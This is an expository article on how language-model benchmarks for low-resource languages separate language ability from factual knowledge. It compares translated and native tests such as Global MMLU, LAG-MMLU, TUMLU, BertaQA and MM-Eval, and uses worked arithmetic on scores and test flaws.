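# Testing Language Ability Rather Than Translated Knowledge: Benchmarks for Language Models in Low-Resource Languages

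## Language ability and knowledge as two things a test can measure

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which people use to answer questions, translate and write. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed scoring rule. Most of the well-known ones began in English. To test how well a model works in Basque or Swahili, a researcher can use a translated benchmark or a native one. A translated benchmark is made from an English one, very often MMLU, a large collection of school and university knowledge questions. A native benchmark uses questions first written in the language itself, for instance for a textbook or an exam. On either kind, a model can fail because it has a poor command of the language or because it lacks the fact that the question asks for, and the score alone does not show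 which.

### Languages with little text

A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on, however many people speak it. Researchers usually measure this by the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in training sets. *Latxa* (Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a family of models for Basque, put English at 46% of the archive and Basque at 0.035%. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) gives 41.06% for English and 0.049% for Basque in a 2026 crawl, or more than 800 English pages for each Basque one. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) gives 40.58% for English in a later crawl from the same year.

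These figures are shares of pages, so they don't account for page length, and they depend on a program that guesses each page's language. Common Crawl's program recognises 160 languages, but people speak several thousand. Burkert and colleagues add that the program probably undercounts languages written in non-Latin scripts.

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much web text it has. Tamil has about 85 million speakers and Basque about 750,000, yet they have the same share in the *M-GATE* table (Tamil's true share is probably somewhat higher, given its script). Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* that Luxembourgish, with some 400,000 speakers, has more text in Common Crawl than Oromo, Sindhi, Sundanese, Igbo or Yoruba, which each have 50 to 100 times as many speakers.

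There is no agreed threshold for calling a language "low-resource". *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) sets it at 0.1% of Common Crawl, which would make both Basque and Tamil low-resource. Burkert and colleagues put both in the middle of three tiers because they also count institutional and digital support. A finding about "low-resource languages" may therefore concern Tamil in one study and only much smaller languages, such as Fijian, in another.

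### Putting a question to a model, and scoring the answer

Most benchmarks in this field are multiple-choice, usually with four options. The simplest procedure is to show the model the question and the lettered options, ask for a letter, and check it against the key. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) do this with every model they test on *INCLUDE-2.0*, a collection of exam questions in 91 languages. They concede that the score then depends partly on whether the model follows the instruction to answer with a letter.

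The other procedure uses the model's probabilities instead of the text it writes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The tester can append each option to the question, multiply the probabilities of the option's tokens, and count the most probable option as the model's choice. This rule puts longer options at a disadvantage, since every extra token lowers the product. Suppose one option has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has four tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The products are 0.25 and about 0.13, so the short option wins, although each token of the long one has a higher probability. Testers correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the product by the option's length, which makes the long option win in this example.

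Scoring by probability suits base models, which have only learned to continue text and may not respond when asked for the letter of an answer choice. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages, scores base models this way and has models tuned to follow instructions write out their answers.

The choice of procedure can change which model ranks highest, so two published scores on the same questions may not be comparable. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, scored six small Norwegian models under two reasonable-looking setups and got largely opposite rankings (a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 is complete reversal). The setups differed in several respects, including how the scores of separate tasks were combined, so the switch from option texts to letters is only part of the cause.

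Any multiple-choice score also includes lucky guesses. Random guessing earns a score called the chance level, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. The largest version of Llama 2 correctly answered 24.16% of Etxaniz and colleagues' four-option questions on Basque proficiency. This is slightly below chance, so it is no evidence that the model knows any Basque. Qian and colleagues describe a standard correction for guessing, which subtracts the chance level from the score and divides the result by the difference between 100% and the chance level. A score at chance becomes 0, and a perfect score becomes 1. A raw score of 65.5% on four-option questions becomes (0.655 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.54.

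### What counts as language ability

Language ability is command of a language's words, grammar and meanings, as distinct from knowledge of facts about the world. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) divide linguistic competence into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is getting the language's forms right. English speakers use it to tell that *blick* could be an English word and *bnick* could not, or to make a verb agree with "the dogs" even when a singular noun comes between them. Functional competence is using the language to do things, such as make a request, persuade somebody or reason about a topic.

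Mahowald and colleagues base the distinction between formal and functional competence on evidence from people. Patients with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and do arithmetic, and in brain scans the areas that respond to sentences show little or no activity during arithmetic. Models need not have the same internal division, but Mahowald and colleagues found their behaviour similarly uneven. They judged models' formal competence in English to be near human level and their functional competence to be patchy. They also warned against assuming that the success in English extends to every other language.

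The distinction between language ability and knowledge differs from the distinction between formal and functional competence. Mahowald and colleagues count word meanings, and how they combine in a sentence, as formal competence. They count general world knowledge as functional, because people can't do much with a language without it. Functional competence therefore includes both some language ability, such as following an unfamiliar passage and answering from what it states, and knowledge of outside facts. A question about the year of a treaty tests that knowledge, while reading comprehension mostly tests language ability, though readers who already know the subject have an advantage.

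A test can also measure metalinguistic knowledge, which is knowledge about a language, such as the name of a grammatical rule. One question in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026), a test made from school materials, asks in English for the Swahili term for the negated form of a verb, which is *ukanusho*. A small child who speaks Swahili may negate verbs correctly without having met the word, and a model could learn the word from a grammar book written in English and still negate verbs incorrectly. An item from *M-GATE*, by contrast, presents the Finnish sentence *Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen* ("We were supposed to go to Thailand") and asks whether it contains an error. It does, since the last word should be *Thaimaahan*. Spotting the error requires a feel for Finnish but not knowledge of the term "illative case".

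In testing theory, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures, and predictive validity is the degree to which its scores forecast performance outside the test. A test can have one without much of the other. For example, a chemistry quiz translated into Basque is a doubtful measure of ability in Basque, but it might forecast quite well how useful a model will be to a Basque pupil revising for a chemistry exam. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, check predictive validity by comparing models' benchmark scores with their ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote on models' answers.

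### One score, two unknowns

A little arithmetic shows why a knowledge question makes an awkward test of language. The following is a deliberate simplification. Let *u* be the chance that a model understands a question and *k* the chance that it knows the answer. If it both understands and knows, it answers correctly. In every other case it guesses among four options. Its expected accuracy is then

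accuracy = *uk* + (1 − *uk*)/4

A model with a good command of the language but modest knowledge might have *u* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.6. The product is 0.54, guessing adds 0.46/4 = 0.115, and the accuracy is 65.5%. A model that knows a great deal but reads the language badly, with *u* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.9, has the same product and therefore the same accuracy. Improving the first model would mean teaching it more facts, while improving the second would mean finding it more text in the language, but nobody could tell from the score which is needed. Rescaling for chance does not help, since it returns the product, 0.54, for both.

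A second measurement does help. If both models answer the same questions in English and understand English perfectly (*u* = 1), the model with modest knowledge scores 70% and the knowledgeable one 92.5%. Dividing each model's rescaled score in the original language by its rescaled score in English gives *u* for the original language: 0.54/0.6 = 0.9 for the model with modest knowledge and 0.54/0.9 = 0.6 for the knowledgeable one. Parallel questions, meaning the same questions in several languages, are attractive because they make this calculation possible.

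Models like the second one exist. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, 125 mathematics problems in Swahili, and it solved 29.3% of them. When they put a correct English translation of each problem at the start of the model's reasoning, it solved 88.0%, which suggests that it could do most of the mathematics but often failed to understand the question in Swahili. Lucky guesses are rare on problems like these, so the same division gives a *u* of about a third.

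Multiplying *u* by *k* is valid only if understanding and knowing are independent, meaning that the model is equally likely to know the answer whether or not it understands the question. In practice, obscure subjects tend to come with rare words, so the two failures tend to coincide. If *u* and *k* are both 0.6, the formula gives an accuracy of 52%. With the same *u* and *k*, accuracy would be 70% if the model failed to understand exactly the questions whose answers it does not know, and 40% if the two failures overlapped as little as possible. The formula also treats understanding as all or nothing, although a model that half-understands a question can often rule out an option or two.

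Independence can also fail when a model can recall a fact only in the language in which it learned it. Romanou and colleagues paired each of their questions with an English translation. Of the region-specific questions that each of the four leading commercial models got right in exactly one of the two languages, between 61% and 73% were right only in the original language. The formula can't account for this result, because a model that understands English at least as well as the local language should never do better in the local language if *k* stays the same.

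Translation errors may explain some of the effect, because another model produced the translations and people did not fully check them. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, averaged 81.1% in the original languages and 75.5% in English on questions unrelated to any region, such as pure mathematics. Local knowledge should give no advantage on these questions, so the gap is a reason to suspect the translations. But it is smaller than the model's 12-point gap on facts recorded mainly in local sources, so bad translation is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Either way, *k* is not quite the fixed stock of facts that the formula assumes, and an estimate of *u* from paired questions is only as reliable as the translation.

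### The claim and its rival

Several benchmark makers have concluded that translated knowledge questions are unsuitable for measuring a model's language ability, and that tests built from a language's own textbooks, exams and grammar measure it more accurately. Burkert and colleagues argue that a model can answer a translated knowledge question by recalling a fact, even if it is insensitive to the language's grammar. Etxaniz and colleagues found that their largest Basque model beat GPT-4 Turbo on questions from an official Basque exam but did worse on trivia, as one would expect if language ability and knowledge are separable.

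Skorobogat and colleagues sorted by hand the errors that one large model made on the earlier version of *INCLUDE-2.0*. Most were factual, and in Bengali and Chinese over 96% came from gaps in knowledge rather than misreading. Those questions were native, so the objection applies to knowledge questions in general, not only translated ones. It applies most to strong models in languages they read well, where *u* is close to 1 and the score follows *k*. But Kang and colleagues' result suggests that for a small model reading Swahili, even a translated test measures a good deal of language ability.

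The rival view is that parallel translated questions are the only practical common measure. If a model scores 80% in German and 50% in Yoruba on the same questions, the difference cannot come from one set covering easier subjects. Native tests do not rule this out. Skorobogat and colleagues, who also criticize translated benchmarks, complain that a native collection may test German on driving-licence questions and French on something else. Burkert and colleagues chose the hardest available sentences separately for each of their 30 languages, and they accept that the scores do not share a fixed standard of difficulty. Native tests can also cost more. Burkert and colleagues needed three professional linguists for each language, while a translated benchmark can cover dozens of languages with machine translation and some checking.

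A test can compare a model's ability across languages without using parallel questions. Skorobogat and colleagues propose having a model translate a text from English into another language and back, then comparing the two English versions. Every language gets the same source texts, as with parallel questions, but the model doesn't have to recall facts such as the year of a treaty.

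## Knowledge questions, translated and written natively

Most translated knowledge tests start from MMLU, whose test set has 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Translators leave the options in their English order, so the same answer key works for every language as long as the translated options keep their English meaning. Researchers have checked this mostly with models from 2024, so the scores below are better evidence about the tests than about current models.

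### Putting MMLU into other languages

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) built *Global MMLU* mostly by machine translation, running MMLU through Google Translate into 41 languages and then improving the result where they could find people to do it. Paid editors worked on four languages, and volunteers corrected questions in another eleven. For ten more, the team used professional translations that OpenAI had already released. The remaining sixteen stayed as Google had translated them.

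The volunteers edited an average of 362 of about 14,000 questions per language, so even in those eleven languages nearly all the text is unedited Google translation. Of the 13 languages that Singh and colleagues class as low-resource, only Swahili and Yoruba have professional translations. Eight, including Hausa, Igbo and Somali, have had no human checking, so the languages where machine translation is likely to be worst have had the least checking.

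Machine translation is not an option for some languages. In *LAG-MMLU*, Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) randomly selected 112 MMLU questions to translate into Latvian and Giriama, a Bantu language with about 700,000 speakers in Kenya. A free online service translated the questions into Latvian, and an annotator corrected them. Translation systems repeatedly misidentified Giriama as Swahili, so one native speaker translated all the questions by hand.

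### What translation does to the questions

In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) audited EU20, a suite of five English tests that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. They first checked the tests' structure and found that the position of the correct answer always matched the English, but some answer options were missing. The problem was worst in HellaSwag, in which a model picks the best of four endings to a passage. There, 327 of 10,042 items had an empty option in at least one language. Thellmann and colleagues suspect that DeepL mishandles the endings because they are often sentence fragments, which makes them hard to separate from the shared passage after translation. In MMLU, text was missing from only 678 of 280,840 translated questions (about 0.24%).

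Errors of meaning were far more common. Thellmann and colleagues gave the translations to three language models and counted an error if at least two of them marked one. The share of items that a majority of the models judged free of errors varied widely between tests:

| Test | What it contains | Items judged free of errors |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions | 72.6% |
| MMLU | School and university knowledge | 66.3% |
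| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 65.2% |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 56.7% |
| HellaSwag | Endings to everyday passages | 19.3% |

In MMLU, the judges found accuracy errors in 15% to 32% of questions, depending on the language, and rated about four in five of these errors serious enough to damage the meaning. Translations into Baltic and Balkan languages tended to be worse than those into Germanic and Romance languages. A model may therefore score lower in Latvian than in Danish partly because the Latvian questions are translated less well.

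People did not review the judges' marks, and even a serious error can leave a question answerable. The Latvian half of LAG-MMLU gives a rough idea of how many questions translation ruins. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 87.5% in English and 82.1% on the uncorrected Latvian. Suppose that it read Latvian perfectly and lost points only because a share *t* of the questions made no sense, so that it had to guess. Then

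0.821 = 0.875(1 − *t*) + 0.25*t*

and *t* is about 0.09. Any weakness in the model's Latvian would make *t* smaller still. The sample is small and the translation service was not DeepL, but 9% is well below the share of MMLU questions that the judges flagged in EU20.

Correcting the machine-translated Latvian by hand raised the average score of six models from 71.3% to 74.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models ranked in the same order on both versions. Etori and colleagues conclude that machine translation may be good enough for comparing models in a language with as much digital text as Latvian. But 112 questions are too few to rule out an effect twice as large, and the conclusion doesn't extend to Giriama.

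Editing can't fix some translated questions. One of the 112 asks what type of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492 "according to the children's nursery rhyme", with the options calm, blue, windy and really big. The translation service put the Latvian adjectives in the wrong grammatical case, and the editor corrected them. But the correct answer, "blue", still comes from an English verse that Latvian readers can't be expected to know. An English speaker who has forgotten the verse can guess the answer because "blue" rhymes with "ninety-two", but the rhyme is lost in Latvian.

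Translation can also change which answers are correct. Etori, Lu and colleagues (2025) later extended LAG-MMLU to 500 questions and found that the option "Not wrong, Wrong" had been translated into Latvian as "Not wrong, Not wrong". This made it identical to another option, but the answer key still lists only one letter as correct. Such mistranslations affected 6% of the questions, and the researchers estimate that they widened the gap between English and Latvian scores by two percentage points.

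Errors like these lower scores, but machine translation can also raise them. On the Yoruba questions in Global MMLU that depend on a particular culture or region, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did clearly better with the machine translation than with the human one. In French, models generally did better with the human translation. Singh and colleagues think the models learned much of their Yoruba from machine-translated text and so process similar text more accurately. If so, a machine-translated test overstates how well they understand what Yoruba speakers write. Google's translation may also stay closer to English phrasing, which would help any model that is stronger in English. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

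### Questions tied to one country

Even a perfect translation of a question about American government still tests knowledge of American government. To find out how common such questions are, Singh and colleagues had at least three people label each of 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from every subject, according to whether the answer requires knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. A majority said it did for 792 questions (28%). The share was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science and mathematics. Among the questions tied to a region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe.

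The 28% is an average over subjects, but MMLU has far more questions on some subjects than on others. The labellers judged every question in the "moral scenarios" subject to be culture-bound, because its instructions refer to moral standards in the US. That subject made up under 2% of their sample but 6% of the 500 questions that Etori and colleagues drew at random. The culture-bound share of all MMLU questions may therefore be higher than 28%.

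Law is the most common subject in the same random draw, with 57 questions. An answer that is correct under American law may be wrong under Latvian law, and a translated question may not specify which country's law applies. A model could therefore be marked wrong for answering according to Latvian law.

Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models on the culture-bound questions and on the culture-neutral ones, and compared both rankings with the ranking on the full sample. Across languages, they counted an average of 5.7 rank changes on the culture-bound questions and 3.4 on the culture-neutral ones. They take this as evidence that cultural bias distorts rankings. However, the culture-neutral questions make up 72% of the full sample, so the two rankings could hardly differ much. The groups also differ in subject. Humanities questions make up 56% of the culture-bound group and 10% of the culture-neutral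 group, so a model that is relatively good at history would rank higher on the culture-bound questions regardless of any cultural bias.

### The case for translation

Many languages would have no test without translation. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) surveyed 2,024 studies from 2021 to 2024, excluding English-only benchmarks. English was still the most common language, and low-resource languages were underrepresented. Translation can fill such gaps quickly by reusing existing questions, as in Global MMLU, which contains almost 590,000 questions across 42 languages.

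Testing many languages can also correct conclusions drawn from a few. In *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated four tasks into 198 languages. They found that results from the languages researchers usually test overstate how well models handle low-resource languages in general. Poor translation into the rarer languages may explain part of this difference, since it would also lower scores. But native tests would not allow a comparison on this scale, because most of the 198 languages have none.

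Translation is also getting better. *Recovered in Translation* describes an automated method that uses extra computation to sample several translations of each item while preserving the structure of the task. Its translations into eight Eastern and Southern European languages scored higher than existing ones, both on an automatic quality metric and when a model acted as judge. Many of the faults in EU20 can also be fixed. Thellmann and colleagues used a program to find the empty options and had DeepL retranslate only those entries.

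The strongest reason to translate is still that every language gets the same questions. This makes scores comparable and lets researchers find the questions that a model answers correctly in English but misses in Latvian.

### English as a control

Every translated question has an English original, so a tester can estimate *u*, the share of questions a model understands. After correcting both scores for guessing, the tester divides the model's score in the other language by its score in English.

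On the 500-question version of LAG-MMLU, OpenAI's o1 scored 92.8% in English and 88.8% in Latvian. Chance level is 25%, so the corrected scores are

English: (0.928 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.904

Latvian: (0.888 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.851

Dividing 0.851 by 0.904 gives about 0.94, so o1 understood an estimated 94% of the Latvian questions. The same calculation for some of the other models that Etori and colleagues tested gives very different results:

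| Model | English | Latvian | Giriama | Estimated *u*, Latvian | Estimated *u*, Giriama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 92.8% | 88.8% | 70.8% | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 78.2% | 54.8% | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4% | 70.2% | 52.2% | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 57.3% | 41.0% | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Mistral Large | 80.0% | 49.3% | 35.6% | 0.44 | 0.19 |

The last three models are within 1.4 points of each other in English, so an English test would barely distinguish them. In Latvian, DeepSeek-R1 apparently understood nearly twice as many questions as Mistral Large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat DeepSeek-R1 by eight points in Latvian, but the estimates of *u* for the two models are almost the same, so most of Claude's lead comes from answering more questions correctly in any language.

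Some faults in the test lower both scores by about the same proportion and therefore hardly change the ratio. Examples are a wrong answer key in the English original and a question about American history that the model can't answer in either language. So although cultural bias is a good reason not to treat a raw MMLU score as a measure of how useful a model is in Nigeria, it distorts an estimate of *u* much less.

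Faults that appear only in the translation do not cancel in the ratio. If a share *t* of the translated questions is unanswerable, the ratio is *u*(1 − *t*) instead of *u*. For o1 in Latvian, a ratio of 0.94 could mean that it understood 94% of sound questions, or that it understood all of them and translation made 6% of the questions unanswerable. If the mistranslations that Etori and colleagues found lowered o1's score by the two points they estimate, its corrected ratio would be 0.97, and mistranslation would account for half of its apparent shortfall in Latvian.

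The problem is worse in Giriama, which has no settled terms for much of MMLU's technical vocabulary, such as "Pauli exclusion principle", so even a fluent speaker might not understand a translated question. Etori and colleagues didn't give the questions to Giriama speakers, so nobody knows what score would count as full understanding.

The estimate also depends on the assumptions of the *u* and *k* model: full understanding of English, equal recall in both languages, and independence between understanding and knowledge. Memorised answers violate the assumption of equal recall. Etori and colleagues point out that models are more likely to have been trained on the English version of MMLU. If that raises only the English score, the ratio understates the model's ability in Latvian.

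The estimate depends on how the model is prompted, even for the same model and language. Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores give a *u* of 0.77 for Latvian when it answers immediately and 0.91 when it first reasons in writing. The English run with reasoning also included worked examples, so the two conditions do not match exactly. Reasoning in writing may help a model work out a sentence it would otherwise misread. o1 always reasons before it answers, which probably accounts for some of its lead in the table.

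### School questions written in the language

Native questions avoid translation errors but can contain others. *TUMLU* (Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues, 2025) has 38,139 middle- and high-school questions in eight Turkic languages, collected from books and websites. They cover eleven subjects, including physics, history, and native language and literature, and most are official or practice questions for university entrance exams. Where students and teachers had written the questions, as in Azerbaijani, native speakers checked a sample and found that about 10% were invalid or had a wrong answer in the key.

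TUMLU's drawback is that its scores don't share a common scale across languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model that Isbarov and colleagues tested, scored 81.0% in Crimean Tatar and 68.6% in Uzbek. Crimean Tatar has far less text, and the higher score doesn't mean that the model knows it better. The Uzbek questions imitate a demanding entrance exam, while the Kazakh mathematics questions stop at middle-school level. Isbarov and colleagues recommend using the collection to compare models within one language, not to compare languages.

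OpenAI's IndQA (2025) has the same limitation. It consists of questions about Indian culture that experts wrote in 12 languages. The questions differ between languages, so OpenAI warns against using its scores to compare languages.

Writing questions natively does not separate knowledge from language either. The clearest sign in TUMLU is in Karakalpak, a language of western Uzbekistan, where Claude answered 95.6% of the physics questions correctly but only 42.2% of those on native language and literature. The gap was only nine points in Turkish, which has much more text online. Physics questions contain formulas, numbers and international terms, so a model can often solve them with limited ability in the language. The language and literature score seems to be a better measure of Karakalpak ability, but wrong answers could also come from gaps in literary knowledge, such as who wrote a particular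 poem.

A model can also score well with a poor command of the language. Isbarov and colleagues ran a language detector over models' answers in Crimean Tatar. The models got most of the questions right, but the detector classified only a small part of their writing as Crimean Tatar. Almost all of it was a mixture of Crimean Tatar and Turkish. Knowing Turkish, a closely related language, may be enough to pick the correct option, but a Crimean Tatar speaker who asked for a letter would notice the mixture.

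One part of TUMLU does hold knowledge constant. Crimean Tatar, Kazakh and Uzbek are each written in both Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert text from one to the other almost without error. Isbarov and colleagues gave models the same questions in both. In Crimean Tatar, all three models they compared did better in Latin script. Since the facts, words and grammar are identical in the two versions, the difference must come from how well the models handle each script. FineWeb 2, a large public collection of training text, has 21.4 million Crimean Tatar words in Latin script and 1.9 million in Cyrillic.

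### Local and global questions in Basque

*BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,756 trivia questions originally written in Basque, with an English version as a control. Each question has three options, so chance level is 33%. Professional translators produced the English version, discarding any question whose answer depended on knowing Basque. About half the questions are local, such as where the pelota champion Julian Retegi was born, and half are global, such as who wrote the James Bond soundtrack.

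| Model | Local, English | Local, Basque | Global, English | Global, Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 71.9% | 71.3% | 91.9% | 90.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.2% | 37.4% | 77.7% | 54.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, further trained on Basque text | 62.6% | 64.9% | 73.6% | 72.2% |

Claude 3 Opus scored about 20 points lower on local questions than on global ones, in both Basque and English. It got 71.3% on the local questions in Basque and did no better on the same questions in English, so it lacked knowledge of the Basque Country rather than skill in Basque. With any native test of local knowledge that has no English version, readers could mistake such a gap in knowledge for poor language ability.

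The results for Llama 2 show where the English control fails. After correction for guessing, the original model's ratio of Basque to English scores is 0.47 on global questions and 0.26 on local ones, so no single *u* for Basque holds across topics. The version trained further in Basque has a ratio of 0.97 on global questions and 1.08 on local ones. The 1.08 cannot be a value of *u*, because no model can understand more than all of the questions. As with Romanou and colleagues' region-specific questions, the model probably recalls local facts more easily in the language it learned them in.

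BertaQA also allows a direct comparison of human and machine translation. Etxaniz and colleagues used NLLB-200, a translation system from 2022, to translate the Basque questions into English for the Basque-trained model. With this translation, the model scored 46.3% on local questions and 65.5% on global ones, against 62.6% and 73.6% with the professional translation. Machine translation therefore lowered the local score by about twice as many points as the global score. Newer systems would probably lower scores less, but the names of villages, dances and local institutions are the sort of words that rarely appear in a translation system's training data.

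The further training on Basque text, much of it news, taught the models about the Basque Country as well as the Basque language, although it was not designed to teach trivia. It raised Llama 2's score on local questions asked in English by 13.5 points, while the score on global questions fell by 4.1. The smallest model in the family gained 6.2 points on local questions and lost 11.1 on global ones. A high score on local questions is therefore indirect evidence that a model was trained on a good deal of Basque text, even though each question tests only knowledge of a fact.

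## Tests made from textbooks and teaching materials

Language textbooks are a natural source of questions about language ability because their sentences require little knowledge of the world beyond names, greetings and classrooms. For a Mongolian test, a program scrambled sentences from a course book or removed a word from them. Models then had to pick the correct version or the missing word. For a Swahili test, a language model extracted facts about the language from Kenyan school materials and wrote questions about them in English.

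### A Mongolian course book

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed *MM-Eval* to measure a model's command of Mongolian separately from its knowledge and reasoning. For the language half, they used *Modern Mongolian Language Textbook I*, published by Peking University Press, which has sentences such as "Now we are learning Mongolian". They scanned the book, corrected the text by hand and discarded sentences that were too long or too short. The test is in Cyrillic, the script used in Mongolia, rather than the traditional Mongolian script used in Inner Mongolia, in China.

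The book supplied two kinds of question. In the 569 word-order questions, the model has to pick out the original sentence from among three shuffled versions. A program made these versions by splitting the sentence at the spaces and shuffling the words, and people checked that the results were ungrammatical. For the 677 fill-the-gap questions, the program removed a word that also appeared in the book's vocabulary lists and offered it alongside three other words from the lists. Zhang and colleagues removed only nouns, pronouns, adjectives and adverbs, because Mongolian verbs take so many endings that removing them could have produced faulty questions.

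The other half is mostly translated. It has 344 knowledge questions, some from an English collection of questions about countries and some written by ChatGPT on subjects such as dates, chemical symbols and everyday life. A commercial system translated them into Mongolian, and people checked the translations. The 250 mathematics problems come from MGSM, an existing multilingual set. Their answers are numbers, so guessing almost never works, while the other three parts offer four options per question, which gives a 25% chance of guessing correctly.

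| Model | Word order | Fill the gap | Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.7% | 72.5% | 80.5% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 86.3% | 60.1% | 70.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.6% | 54.8% | 66.3% | 6.0% |
| GLM4 9B | 66.3% | 32.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 28.1% | 59.0% | 5.0% |

(The paper's discussion credits Qwen2 with the 72.5% on fill-the-gap questions, but its results table gives that score to GPT-4 Turbo.)

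Qwen2 and GLM4 are less than a point apart on the knowledge questions, a difference of three questions out of 344, but 23 points apart on the fill-the-gap questions. After correction for guessing, Qwen2 scores 0.40 on the fill-the-gap questions and GLM4 only 0.09, so GLM4 could hardly complete sentences from a beginners' book. With 677 questions, that difference is far too large to be luck. The answer format is also an unlikely cause, because GLM4 had to reply with a single letter on the knowledge questions too. Anyone choosing between the two models for use in Mongolian would have learned almost nothing from the knowledge scores.

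GLM4 read the language badly but answered nearly two thirds of the knowledge questions correctly, and it may have done so by recognising a word or two in each. One printed example asks for the capital of Japan, and both the country's name and the correct option, *токио*, look much the same in Russian. Another asks how many hours there are in a day, and its options are the numerals 24, 48, 12 and 36. All five models did better on the knowledge questions than on the fill-the-gap ones, which fits this explanation, although the knowledge questions may also simply be easy.

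The knowledge questions put the five models in the same order as the fill-the-gap and word-order questions. But they did not show the size of the differences between the models, which matters most to somebody deciding whether a model is usable at all.

It is less clear what the fill-the-gap questions measure. Zhang and colleagues call them a test of semantics (the meanings of words and sentences), but they allowed pronouns as wrong options when the answer was a noun, and adverbs when it was an adjective. In three of the four printed examples, the right answer is the only noun or the only adjective among the options. One sentence means "This is my _ Bat", and the options are "friend", "who", "they" and "you". A model can answer this correctly by using the rule that a noun has to follow "my", whatever the noun means. The questions still test language ability, because they require some Mongolian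 and hardly any knowledge of the world, but they mix grammar with meaning.

### A clue in the punctuation

All five models scored higher on word order than on filling gaps, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that models handle Mongolian syntax better than semantics. A flaw in the word-order questions makes that conclusion unreliable.

Because the program split sentences only at spaces, the full stop or question mark stayed attached to the last word and moved with it. One of the printed questions has these options:

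- А. *нэр баатар. миний*
- B. *баатар. нэр миний*
- C. *баатар. миний нэр*
- D. *миний нэр баатар.*

The answer is D, "My name is Baatar". A reader who knows no Mongolian can find it because only D ends in a full stop. The full stop also reveals the answer in the other three word-order examples in the paper's appendix and in a fifth in its diagram of the method. The printed sentences have no capital letters, which would have revealed the first word, but they keep the full stop.

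Five examples cannot show how many of the 569 questions have the flaw, but some arithmetic gives an idea. Suppose that the shuffling was random. A four-word sentence has 23 wrong orders, and in five of them the last word happens to stay in place. The chance that three different wrong options all avoid those five orders is

18/23 × 17/22 × 16/21 ≈ 0.46

So in 46% of such questions, only the right answer would end in punctuation. In the rest, at least one wrong option would too, and a test-taker relying on punctuation would have to guess among two or more. Overall, a program that always picked an option ending in punctuation would be right about 71% of the time. The figure is 70% for three-word sentences and higher for longer ones.

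The true figure may be higher still, because random shuffling would make all five examples flawed only about 2% of the time. The human check could explain this. Mongolian sentences normally end in a verb, and the order of the words before it is fairly free, so a shuffle that leaves the last word in place is more likely to be grammatical, and the checkers would have rejected it. Zhang and colleagues published the questions, so anyone can count the flawed ones.

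There is no evidence that any model used the clue. Llama 3.1 cannot have used it consistently, because it scored 54.1%, well below what is possible from the punctuation alone. But the conclusion about syntax is doubtful even if no model used the clue, because a score is evidence of grammatical ability only to the extent that it exceeds what a test-taker with no grammar could achieve. Here that is at least 70% instead of 25%. GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-V2.5 scored comfortably above 70%, while the three small models scored below it or barely above it.

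Qwen2's corrected score on word order depends on how it answered when it did not know the order. If it guessed blindly, the score is (0.726 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.63, which is better than its 0.40 on filling gaps. If it used the punctuation, the score is (0.726 − 0.70)/0.30, or 0.09, which is much worse than 0.40. The published scores fit both explanations, so they don't show whether Qwen2 is better at syntax or semantics.

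The comparison between syntax and semantics would be doubtful even with the punctuation removed. The wrong options in the word-order questions are scrambled sentences, while Zhang and colleagues chose plausible wrong words for the fill-the-gap questions. Subtler word-order errors would have made syntax look harder, and less plausible words would have made semantics look easier. Deleting the final punctuation from every option would take only a line or two of code, and rerunning the models would show how much their scores depended on it.

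### Newer Mongolian tests

The best-known models of 2024 are now obsolete, and researchers have since built other tests of Mongolian. None of these tests includes a corrected version of the textbook questions, and most cover the traditional script, so they do not establish how well models handle Mongolian syntax in Cyrillic.

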